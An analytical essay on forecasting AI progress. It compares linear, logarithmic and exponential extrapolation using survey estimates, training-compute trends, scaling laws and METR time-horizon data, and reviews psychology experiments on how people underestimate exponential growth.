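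The figure for brain size is true only on a logarithmic scale. A chimpanzee has about 28 billion neurons and a human about 86 billion, so in absolute terms the chimpanzee is a third of the way to the human count. Measured in orders of magnitude from a roundworm, which has 302 neurons, the chimpanzee is 94% of the way. Xu and Shulman need the logarithmic scale because they compare judged progress with orders of magnitude of compute.

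The example has other weaknesses. Humans owe much of their capability to language and the knowledge they have accumulated with it over thousands of generations, and a person who grew up without either would seem much closer to a chimpanzee. Hanson also asked about separate subfields. A chimpanzee would score close to 100% on eyesight and grip but close to zero on language, so its overall rating depends on which subfields are included. Finally, the example is a single case, and humans both do the rating and set the 100% mark.

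The surveys offer at best modest support for end-loading. Acceleration was the most common answer in both, but the 2016 answers about hardware costs came closer to the logarithmic pattern needed to produce a straight line. Respondents in both surveys had also not yet observed the last stretch of progress.

Another possibility is that the early percentages were too low. If a field had covered 20% of the distance during one thousandfold rise, four more rises at the same rate would cover the rest, without progress speeding up near the end. The comparison with evolution rules out a small share combined with a constant rate, but it does not show which of these two assumptions is wrong.

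### Three thousandfold rises since 2012

The growth in compute since Hanson's first answers can now be measured. AlexNet, the neural network that won a major image recognition contest in 2012, trained for five to six days on two graphics cards. Synced (2018) gives its training compute as 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, or about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Human Progress' *Training Computation of Notable AI Has Doubled Every Six Months* quotes a figure of 100 million times AlexNet's compute for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for that model.

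The largest training run of 2026 is harder to establish, because developers rarely publish how much compute they use. The largest known run in Epoch AI's summary is still Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031* suggests 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest models of 2026. Developers could have gone somewhat higher. In *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) expected the largest data center's monthly capacity to more than double by the end of 2026, which would allow about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months. But such a run ties up a company's chips, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that for a time companies got similar gains much more cheaply by training existing models to reason.

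The uncertainty hardly affects the number of thousandfold increases in compute since AlexNet. Grok 4 used a billion times as much as AlexNet, which is three such increases (1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000). The higher estimate for 2026 gives 3.1, and a three-month run at full capacity would give 3.2.

Including the rise before 2012, the growth in computing power since 1992 amounts to four such increases. If each one took AI 5–10% of the way from its 1992 level to human level, AI should now be 20–40% of the way there. Counting years instead gives 8.5–17%, so measuring by compute more than doubles the estimate.

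The difference between counting years and counting compute is clearest for language processing. Claire Cardie's answer of 20% gives 33% by 2026 if one counts years and about 80% if one counts compute. Given what language models can now do, 80% is much closer to the truth. For analogy, Melanie Mitchell's 5% becomes 20% instead of 8.5%, which still looks low. For robotic grasping, Aaron Dollar's answer of under 1% becomes under 4%, and it is hard to say whether counting compute helps. Cardie also gave the highest percentage in Hanson's survey, so her success may be due more to her judgement than to the method.

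At the pace since 2012, a thousandfold rise in computing power takes less than five years. If each rise brings 10% of the progress needed, the remaining 60% would take until about 2054. At 5% per rise, the remaining 80% would take until 2101. These dates are not serious forecasts, because they require 18 and 48 more orders of magnitude of computing power, and chips and money together can supply about nine. But they show how much Hanson's estimate of two to four centuries depended on computing power growing no faster than it had before.

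However, the growth figures for before and after 2012 are not strictly comparable. Xu and Shulman's thousandfold rise is in how much compute a fixed share of the economy could buy. Since AlexNet, the compute developers used for single training runs has risen a billionfold, mostly because they spent more. A researcher with half a billion dollars in 2012 could have trained something far larger than AlexNet. On Xu and Shulman's trends for money and hardware, compute would have grown only about a hundredfold since 2012, which is two-thirds of a thousandfold rise on a logarithmic scale. Their measure therefore gives the same 8.5–17% as counting years.

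Compute figures for training runs also leave out the experiments that precede them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates all the compute that five leading developers use, which is closer to what researchers have available, but it has no comparable estimate for the university groups of 2012. A FLOP today also often uses less precise numbers than it did on AlexNet's chips, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* makes no adjustment for this. Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they achieve more with each FLOP. According to OpenAI's *AI and Efficiency*, matching AlexNet's performance took 44 times less compute by 2020 than in 2012.

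Comparing training runs only with each other removes the largest mismatch. On the trend Sevilla and colleagues found, the training compute of milestone systems rose about 2,500-fold in the 20 years before 2012. The billionfold rise since then equals 2.7 successive rises of that size, which puts AI 18–37% of the way to human level today. Even if the estimate for Grok 4 were wrong by a factor of ten, those percentages would change by no more than three points.

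## How ability rises with inputs, and when a straight line is right

A forecast that credits AI with 5–10% of the distance for every thousandfold rise in compute assumes that multiplying the inputs by a given factor always adds the same amount of ability. Ability might instead rise in proportion to the inputs, or follow an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends, and these relations give very different dates for the same growth in inputs.

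### Ability in proportion to inputs

Suppose a field's inputs grow fourfold a year, and the share of the distance it has covered to a goal is proportional to them. If the share is 1% now, it will be 4% in one year, 16% in two and 64% in three, and it will reach 100% in log 100 / log 4 ≈ 3.3 years. A straight-line forecast based on the past year, when the share rose by 0.75 percentage points from 0.25% to 1%, would give 132 years for the remaining 99 points.

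The straight-line forecast is 40 times too long here because the share is so small. At 25%, last year's gain would be 18.75 points and the straight line would give four years, when the true answer is one. When growth is proportional, straight-line forecasts are therefore furthest off if they start from small shares like those in Hanson's survey.

A linear forecast can be far too slow even when returns diminish. If ability rises with the square root of inputs, and inputs quadruple every year, ability doubles every year. A field at 1% then reaches 100% in 6.6 years, while extending last year's gain of half a percentage point in a straight line gives 198 years. The same holds for any fixed power between 0 and 1: if inputs grow exponentially, ability does too, with a longer doubling time.

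### The Human Genome Project

Kurzweil often illustrates proportional progress with the Human Genome Project, the public effort to read the roughly three billion bases (chemical letters) of human DNA. It began in 1990 with a 15-year schedule. Kurzweil told Fortune that only 1% was done after seven years and that critics then called the goal impossible. A straight-line forecast from that point would have put completion another 693 years away. But seven doublings turn 1% into 128%, so doubling every year would have finished the project on time.

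The 1% is hard to reconcile with what one of the project's leaders remembered. Russo reports in *Stepping Up Mouse Sequencing* that Bob Waterston, who directed the sequencing center at Washington University in St. Louis, said in a talk that the share was 10% when the project accelerated in 1998. If both figures are right, the total rose about tenfold in a year. If it had only doubled, it would have been about 5% in 1997. The two men may have counted different things, because centers produced rough sequence before they produced finished sequence.

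Kurzweil's version also leaves out that so little was done by then because sequencing had not yet been the project's main job. *New goals for the U.S. Human Genome Project* (1998) reports that the project had met all its major goals for 1993–98. It makes sequencing the main emphasis of the next five years and brings the completion date forward by two years, to the end of 2003. The centers bought better machines and expanded, partly because a private company, Celera, had announced that it would sequence the genome first.

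The Human Genome Project aimed to sequence 500 million bases a year at under 25 cents per base. By November 2002 its sequencing centers had reached more than 1,400 million a year at under 9 cents per base, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory. They had finished a working draft in the summer of 2000, more than a year early, and declared the sequence complete in April 2003.

Kurzweil's conclusion still holds after the correction. Extending 10% in eight years along a straight line puts completion in 2070, 67 years too late. But the growth came from decisions to spend money and buy machines, and the planners could forecast it because they knew how many bases remained and what each one cost. Nobody has a comparable count of the work that remains for AI.

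The last part of the genome also took far longer to sequence than the trend implied. The 2003 sequence left out about 8% of the genome, mostly repetitive stretches that the machines of the time could not read reliably. A different group of researchers filled in these gaps in 2022.

### Ability that rises with the logarithm of inputs

Suppose that every tenfold increase in inputs adds ten percentage points of progress. Inputs that grow fourfold a year take 1.7 years to grow tenfold, so the field gains six points a year. If it has covered 40% and inputs keep growing at the same rate, the remaining 60 points will take ten years, which is also what a straight line gives.

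This is a demanding condition, because the inputs must multiply a millionfold during those ten years. If their growth drops to 1.3 times a year, a tenfold increase takes almost nine years and the field gains only 1.1 points a year, which is about five times slower (log 4 / log 1.3 = 5.3). The 60 points would then take 53 years if the drop comes today, or 31 years if it comes after five years. A forecaster could not foresee either drop from past progress alone, and so has to look at the inputs as well.

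### S-shaped scores

Test scores cannot grow exponentially for long, because they cannot exceed 100%. They typically follow an S-shaped curve. At first a new test is too hard for every model, then models improve on it quickly, and finally only the hardest or faulty questions remain. The usual formula for this curve is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which rises from 0 to 1 and is steepest at its midpoint.

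When a score follows a logistic curve, the odds of success (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one) multiply by the same factor every year. If the score rose from 2% to 10% in the past year, the odds rose from 2/98 to 10/90, a factor of 5.4. The table compares this curve with a straight line and with a forecast that the score itself will keep growing fivefold each year.

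| Years from now | Logistic curve | Straight line | Fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 38% | 18% | 50% |
| 2 | 77% | 26% | 250% |
| 3 | 95% | 34% | 1,250% |

The straight line predicts the rise much too late. But a forecaster who draws a new line two years from now, after the score has jumped from 38% to 77%, will predict 116% for the following year. A straight line can predict progress that is too slow or too fast on the same curve, depending on when the forecaster draws it.

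### What scaling laws measure

Some of the best evidence about how AI performance changes with compute comes from scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's error to the resources used to train it. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and measured their loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. The loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of about −0.05.

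A tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts the loss by 11%, and a thousandfold increase cuts it by 29%. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind later added a minimum loss to the formula, since no model can predict text perfectly. Loss falls even more slowly than in the logarithmic relation, because each tenfold increase in compute reduces it by a slightly smaller amount than the one before.

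In a 2025 essay, *Inference Scaling and the Log-x Chart*, the philosopher Toby Ord warned that companies present steady gains on charts with a logarithmic horizontal axis, which hides how quickly the required compute rises. OpenAI's o3 model, for example, used 172 times as much compute to raise its score on the ARC-AGI puzzle test from 76% to 88% in December 2024, but on a logarithmic axis that increase in compute looks small.

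Ord's warning, like the ten-year example above, is that a straight line on such a chart continues only while someone pays for the next tenfold increase. The warning is less reliable as a guide to what a given ability will cost, because better algorithms and cheaper chips keep lowering the price of reaching any fixed score. Loss is also a poor measure of usefulness. Much of it comes from words that nobody could predict, and a small reduction can be enough for a model to follow an argument it would otherwise lose track of.

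The Epoch Capabilities Index is closer to what people mean by ability. It undoes the S-shape of individual tests by giving each model an ability θ and each test a difficulty b and a slope a, and assuming that the model's score is σ(a(θ − b)), where σ is the logistic function. A fixed gain in θ then multiplies the odds of success on a given test by a fixed factor. The score in the table above would rise in a straight line on such an index.

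The index's straight-line growth fits the logarithmic relation, except that the line became steeper with reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early data on four measures and checked how well each predicted the following months. On three of the measures, including the index, separate lines for reasoning models and other models did best overall.

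On the fourth measure, a coding test called WeirdML, a single line fitted best. That test allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not specifically trained their models for those conditions. Epoch AI also notes that the three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. A straight line on this kind of scale was therefore a good forecast until developers found a new way to train models.

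### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures ability by time horizon, which has no upper limit and is expressed in familiar units. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, using a success rate of 50%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the horizon is measured. Skilled professionals with an average of about five years' experience attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An AI system then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve, p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where p is the system's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The horizon is h, the value of t at which that chance is one half.

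OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Its 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long the AI works on them. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

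In the original data, the horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, growing 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR revised its tasks in 2026, estimates that the horizon has recently grown about tenfold a year, doubling every 3.6 months. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once spending on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) is a sizable fraction of all compute spending and can no longer grow faster than the total.

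The trend shows that an estimate of how far AI has come toward a goal depends heavily on the unit. Suppose the goal is a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds in February 2019. By August 2025, GPT-5 had covered 1.4% of the distance in hours, and a straight line through the two models puts the goal more than 460 years away. But GPT-5 had covered 12 of the 18.2 doublings needed, or 66%, and the remaining 6.2 would take 3.6 years at seven months each.

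*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that there is no correct choice of scale. Measuring how fast AI is improving requires a scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. Lewis finds no such scale for AI, so the same progress can look steady on one scale and explosive on another.

This is a serious objection to the claim that AI itself is improving exponentially, but it weakens a forecast of when the horizon will reach 167 hours less, because that date is the same on every scale. The forecaster only needs a scale on which the past trend has a simple shape, and can check this against the data. A researcher who says that a field is "5% of the way" hasn't given a scale that can be checked.

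The doublings may not be equally hard, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Frontier models crossed the 2-to-30-minute range in roughly 2023 and 2024. Their horizons have grown at least as fast since then, so the underlying progress has probably sped up.

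The times humans take on the tasks are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for this uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in the times could make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3. An error of that size would move a forecast by 1.2 doublings, or four to eight months at the rates above.

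### Exponential or S-curve

Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher at Anthropic, argued for extending METR's trend in a September 2025 blog post, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. He thought people who concluded from AI's mistakes that progress would soon stop were repeating an error many made in early 2020, when they dismissed Covid-19 while cases were doubling. Based on the trend, he expected models to be able to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026.

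Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, interpreted the same data differently. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models and found that its inflection point, where growth stops getting steeper, had already passed, on June 6, 2025. METR had placed it far in the future.

Both results can come from nearly the same data because the early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential. METR chooses not to fit logistic curves because small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings. The methods also weight the models differently. Ge and colleagues minimised the logistic curve's error in units of time, where a 10% error for GPT-5 (14 minutes) is larger than the entire horizon of GPT-4, so their curve mostly fits the latest few models. METR minimised the error in the logarithm, where a 10% error counts the same for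 every model, so its curve fits the whole history.

The logistic curve can be tested against later models. A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection point with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, so a curve that passes close to it must level off below about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even the bottom of that range is above five hours.

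Schrittwieser's forecast did better. Eight-hour tasks were 1.8 doublings beyond the length GPT-5 could handle. Models would have reached eight hours in about September 2026 if that length doubled every seven months, or March if it doubled every four. Opus 4.6 reached it in February, measured at 50% reliability on METR's tasks.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more interesting model, which the same results do not refute. It multiplies two logistic curves, one for a model's basic abilities and one for the gains from reasoning. The fitted curve for basic abilities passed its inflection point in November 2024, just after the first reasoning model appeared, and the curve for reasoning was projected to pass its own in June 2026. They prove that a product of several such curves, each starting later than the last, can keep growing rapidly until the final one flattens. If this model is right, the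 exponential trend has depended on new breakthroughs arriving as the gains from old ones ran out.

Their combined forecast stays close to METR's until July 2026 and then flattens, so models from the second half of 2026 are the first real test of it. A logistic curve's percentage growth has already fallen to half its early rate at the inflection point, well before the curve looks flat on an ordinary scale. So the slowdown should be visible on a logarithmic scale by now.

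METR's older tasks could not show whether exponential improvement had continued, because they give unreliable results for time horizons above 16 hours. In November 2026 METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's summary, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), exponential improvement has continued on some abilities, but models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

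The forecast plateau has not appeared on tasks whose answers computers can check. If Ge and colleagues attribute this to another breakthrough, their model cannot date a plateau unless someone can predict when breakthroughs will stop. They acknowledge that the data cannot settle that question without knowledge of the field.

A stronger challenge to the trend is that the horizon may not reflect how well AI does real research work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use on their own research. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If the horizon on real work lagged by a constant factor of 33, it would be five doublings behind, or 20 months at four months per doubling. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more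 slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026. If that continues, the gap will widen, and dates for real research work based on METR's trend will be too early.

### What a slowdown in compute would do

The rule that the time horizon slows in step with compute, from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, rests on two assumptions. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume that the horizon depends on effective compute, and that better algorithms come from experiments, which also require compute. If the horizon and compute have both grown exponentially at steady rates, it follows that the horizon rises as a power of effective compute, and that

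growth rate of the horizon = c × growth rate of compute,

where c is a constant and both growth rates are slopes on a logarithmic scale. Halving the growth rate in this sense means going from fourfold to twofold a year, since two doublings a year become one.

To test the power law, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share nearly the same algorithms. A single slope fitted 30 data points well over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute (R² = 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect fit). They estimate that a tenfold increase in training compute, with algorithms unchanged, multiplies the horizon by about 2.8. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, though less after an adjustment for training efficiency. Two families are limited evidence, and if the flattening is real, the forecasts would be too early.

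OpenAI's spending projections imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. On those projections, the delay for month-long tasks is four years at 50% reliability and seven years at 80%. Higher targets are delayed longer because more of the remaining growth falls after the slowdown. If compute growth instead dropped more sharply, from fourfold to 1.3-fold a year, a doubling time of seven months would become about three years.

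The size of these delays depends on the assumption that compute, not researchers, limits the search for better algorithms. If the model also includes human researchers, halving compute growth still cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45%, instead of 50%. AI systems that do research could change the result much more, because their number and quality can grow far faster than a company's staff.

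### Acceleration at Anthropic

There is now some evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and examined internal data on its models, compute and staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in compute is not the cause, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

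The measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which steady exponential growth in inputs should give a straight line. A doubling of the slope means that a forecaster who extended the old line would still have predicted too little, despite avoiding the ordinary linear mistake.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the effect on researchers' productivity must be much larger than twofold. If chips contribute no extra growth, algorithmic progress has to run perhaps two to three times as fast to double the growth of effective compute. Finding better algorithms requires both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of labour productivity, so labour has to become four to nine times as productive. She suggests the present figure may be about tenfold,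 since good ideas get harder to find as researchers use them up. Better models could then speed up research further, in which case progress would outpace even the new, steeper line.

The evidence for a lasting change in slope is still limited. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds the acceleration convincing but accepts that the public models alone would also fit a single jump in ability followed by progress at the old rate. Ruling that out requires the unreleased models. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

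Small differences in that number have very large effects. Suppose the time horizon had been doubling every four months and its growth speeds up in the same proportion as the index. Over two years, it would grow 64-fold at the old pace, about 340-fold if progress is 1.4 times as fast, and 4,096-fold if progress is twice as fast. At the ends of METR's range, it would grow about 97-fold or 170,000-fold.

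## Laboratory evidence that people underestimate exponential growth

Kurzweil claimed that people intuitively expect linear growth. Psychologists test this by showing people a made-up quantity that multiplies by the same factor every year and asking how large it will be some years later. Most people answer too low, often by a large factor. Researchers call this tendency exponential growth bias.

### The pollution index

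The psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria published the first experiment of this kind in 1975. In one problem, a pollution index was 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years, and participants used intuition to estimate what it would be five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before. The numbers are the first five powers of e, rounded, so the correct answer is e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

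In a study described by Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of participants gave less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it. *Underestimation of money growth and pensions* (McGowan, Lunn and Robertson, 2019) reports that the study also found that trained professionals underestimated exponential growth.

Wagenaar and Sagaria modeled the answers by assuming that when a series grows by a factor of eᵇ each year, people continue it as if the factor were α·e^(βb). The parameter β is the fraction of the growth rate that people take into account, and α is their general willingness to give large numbers. Both equal 1 for someone who extrapolates correctly. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) report in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* that the fitted α had been 1 or slightly higher, but β had typically been below 0.2.

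For the pollution index, b is 1. A person with α = 1 and β = 0.2 multiplies the index by e^0.2, or 1.22, each year. Starting from 148, they would estimate about 400 after five years. The true value is 55 times that estimate.

This is lower than a straight line would give. The index rose by 93 in the last year, and adding 93 in each of the next five years gives 613. Someone with β = 0.2 expects it to rise by only 33 in the next year, so they expect growth to slow sharply. In experiments that asked for a forecast year by year, people used the same multiplier at every step, which is the right kind of rule for exponential growth, but their multiplier was far too small.

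### More data points

Wagenaar and Timmers tested whether people do better when they see more of the curve, using 128 psychology students at Leiden. Some students saw the rise from 3 to 148 as three numbers (3, 20, 148), others as five, and others as seven (3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148). They had 20 seconds for each problem and were asked what value the series would reach "provided that the process goes on uninhibited".

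The students who saw three numbers gave answers about three times higher than those who saw seven. Wagenaar and Timmers had predicted this direction because they thought people judge growth from the first few differences in a series, which are smaller when the same rise is divided among more points. The result contradicts a theory that people fit the simplest polynomial that passes through the numbers, which predicted answers of 737 for three numbers and 4,035 for seven.

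Seeing fewer numbers led the students to give larger answers but did not make them more sensitive to the growth rate. Over the forecast period, the slowest series should have grown 55-fold and the steepest about 600-fold. In the fitted model, students who saw five numbers multiplied the last one by 2.9 for the slowest series and by 3.5 for the steepest. The steepest series grew fivefold a year, the same rate Epoch AI estimates for the training compute of frontier language models.

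The task may have made the students look worse than they were. In 12 of the 16 problems, the experimenters had added a constant of about 100, 200 or 300 to every number, so a student looking for a steady multiplier would not have found one.

Wagenaar and Timmers had already seen the same effect in experiments without numbers, though they did not publish the results until 1979. People judged how fast duckweed was spreading over a pond. They underestimated fast growth, and they did worse when they saw more stages of it. McGowan and colleagues add that the bias appeared even in students who had been taught about it.

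### Errors in the 1975 experiment

The 1975 study is still the usual citation for exponential growth bias, but it is not reliable. Hamann (2022) calls it "seriously flawed" in *On getting it right by being wrong*, a critique in the journal PNAS. Hamann presents the case as a reminder that even experienced researchers readily underestimate exponential growth, and complains that later researchers repeated errors for decades that they should have caught.

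This criticism matters most for the figures that people quote. The share of participants who gave "less than half the correct answer" is meaningful only if the researchers calculated the correct answer properly. When growth is this fast, a mistake as small as counting one year too few divides that answer by 2.7.

In the 1978 paper, students saw five yearly numbers and had to say what value the series would reach after another five years. Taken literally, that means five more steps and an answer of 22,000 for the pollution series, but Wagenaar and Timmers counted four steps and used 8,100 as the correct answer. A standard that is too low makes people's errors look smaller than they are. Counting five steps would hardly change the estimate of β, which is close to zero either way.

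The 90% and two-thirds figures and the 1975 estimates of β should therefore carry little weight. The evidence that people's answers are too low is much stronger. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, took 22,026 as the correct answer and still found gross underestimation, although people did much better when the same series ran downwards. But these follow-up studies came from the same small group of researchers and used similar tasks, so work by other researchers using other tasks is a better test.

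### Savings and debt

Economists have tested the bias with compound interest, where a known growth rate gives one correct answer. McGowan and colleagues asked 77 members of the Irish public, recruited for a television programme about personal finance, what €1,000 would be worth after five years at 5%. The median answer was €1,250, which is what simple interest of €50 a year would give. The correct answer is €1,276, so the median was only €26 too low.

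Underestimating exponential growth leads to large errors over long periods. The same people estimated how much they would have if they paid in €1,000 every year for 40 years. The correct answer is €126,840. The median estimate was 34% of that, or about €43,000, which is barely more than the €40,000 they would have paid in.

In *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, Levy and Tasoff (2012) paid a representative US sample for accurate answers to financial questions and let them use calculators or ask friends. They also replaced the older model, which implies an error even before any interest compounds. Under that model with β = 0.2, someone told that an account pays 5% would expect only about 1% after a year.

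In Levy and Tasoff's model, people let only a fraction s of the interest compound and treat the rest as simple interest. They expect a sum P, invested at rate i for t years, to grow to

P × [(1 + s·i)ᵗ + (1 − s)·i·t].

The formula gives correct compound growth when s is 1 and straight-line growth when s is 0. The median s was 0.53, and 96% of people had an s below 1. About a third of the sample ignored compounding completely, which corresponds to an s of 0. One dollar growing at 9% a year for ten years becomes $2.37, but someone with the median s expects $2.02, and someone who ignores compounding expects $1.90.

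People with the bias also tend to have worse finances. Stango and Zinman found in 2009 that Americans who misjudged compound interest in two national surveys had more short-term debt relative to their income, held less of their wealth in stocks and had a lower net worth. That result relied on a single survey question with no reward for accuracy. In Levy and Tasoff's sample, complete accuracy was associated with 62% higher savings than complete bias, after controlling for income, education and age. People who understand compounding may save more for other reasons, so neither result proves that the bias causes the difference.

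These experiments support the 1975 study's main conclusion without relying on its data or its calculation of the right answer. However, the error was smaller at the growth rates savers encounter.

### Education and awareness

AI researchers know more mathematics than the average saver, and many of them plot exponential trends in their work. The closest evidence on whether this keeps them from underestimating exponential growth comes from other educated groups, and it is mixed.

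General education does not seem to help. Levy and Tasoff found that neither education nor age correlated with their measure of accuracy. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, tested 227 students at Swiss universities in March 2020, when the news was full of warnings about the exponential spread of Covid-19. The sample excluded students of mathematics, science and engineering.

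About half of the students read that 974 people had an infectious disease and that cases were growing by 26% a day. Without a calculator, they estimated how many cases there would be after 30 days. The correct answer was about one million, but the median answer was 15,000. Linear growth at the first day's rate would give about 8,600, so the typical student allowed for some compounding but far too little. With growth of 9% a day, the correct answer was 13,000 and the median was 5,000.

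In the older model, with α = 1, these medians correspond to a β of about 0.4 for the fast epidemic and 0.6 for the slow one. Both are well above the 0.2 found in the early experiments. The strength of the bias evidently depends on the task, so no single value of β can correct a person's forecasts.

Mathematical knowledge may help more. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. They extended straight lines accurately but underestimated exponential trends when the data were noisy. Those with more mathematical knowledge made smaller errors.

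McGowan and colleagues also tested 39 people, nearly all academics, at a conference on economics and psychology. The participants had 30 seconds to estimate what €1,000 would be worth after 30 years at 5% interest. The median answer was €4,500, close to the correct €4,322. But about a quarter of the answers were no higher than about €2,500, the amount that simple interest, which grows linearly, would give. Another quarter were about €17,000 or more, at least almost four times the correct value.

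As a group, the academics did not tend to answer too low, but any one of them could be badly wrong. They were also better placed than most people to answer well, because researchers in economic psychology are among the people most likely to have heard of exponential growth bias.

Knowing about the bias is not enough to avoid it. Among Schonger and Sele's students given a growth rate, 83% thought most other participants had answered the 26% question too low, but 90% had also answered too low themselves. Students given a doubling time instead were more accurate, but two-thirds of them still answered too low. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021) also found large underestimates among 122 people tested during the pandemic.

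People also have trouble noticing their own errors. In another experiment, Levy and Tasoff offered participants the chance to buy the correct answer. Participants' mistakes cost them $13.94 on average, but they were willing to pay only $5.76 for the correct answer.

In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) gave financially literate business students 14 questions, first without a calculator and then with one. The students greatly overrated the accuracy of their unaided answers. They were also willing to pay too much for the calculator, because they did not realise how many of their errors came from using the wrong method.

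That distinction between arithmetic and method matters for AI forecasts. A researcher who publishes a forecast has time to calculate 1.26³⁰ on a computer, but they would still go wrong if they did not notice that the quantity compounds, or if they answered a survey quickly without calculating anything.

### Misjudging growth and doubting it

A forecast that falls short of the trend may reflect exponential growth bias, but it may also reflect an expectation that growth will slow. Suppose someone knows training compute has grown fivefold a year and predicts a 100-fold rise over the next five years. If growth continues at the same rate, the rise will be 3,125-fold. The forecaster may have misjudged what five years of fivefold growth add up to, which is a perceptual error. Or they may expect growth to slow to 2.5-fold a year, which would give about 100-fold.

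A forecaster who expects growth to slow may be right. For example, some people in 2023 may have correctly doubted that sales of AI computing power would keep growing sixfold a year, since growth soon fell to 2.5-fold a year. To tell such doubt from a misperception of exponential growth, one has to ask forecasters for the growth rate they expect as well as the final amount. Someone who answers "fivefold a year" and "100-fold in five years" has made a mistake, because fivefold growth each year would give 3,125-fold in five years.

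Some of the laboratory results don't separate underestimating exponential growth from expecting growth to slow down. Ryan and Evers (2021) found that 77% of people's predictions of future Covid-19 cases were too low, but some of those people may have expected the epidemic to slow. The same objection applies even to the pollution index. The 1978 instructions were to assume that growth would continue, but a sensible person might find it hard to believe in an index that rises about 150-fold in five years. Most real growth eventually levels off, so outside the laboratory a habit of expecting this would often be useful.

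People who give low forecasts may expect growth to slow down. That is much less likely when the forecast is for a bank account with a fixed rate, and impossible when the question is about the past. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020), people estimated how many coronavirus cases there had been on each of the previous five days. Their average estimates rose in almost a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the growth over that period by 46%. Some may simply have remembered the numbers badly.

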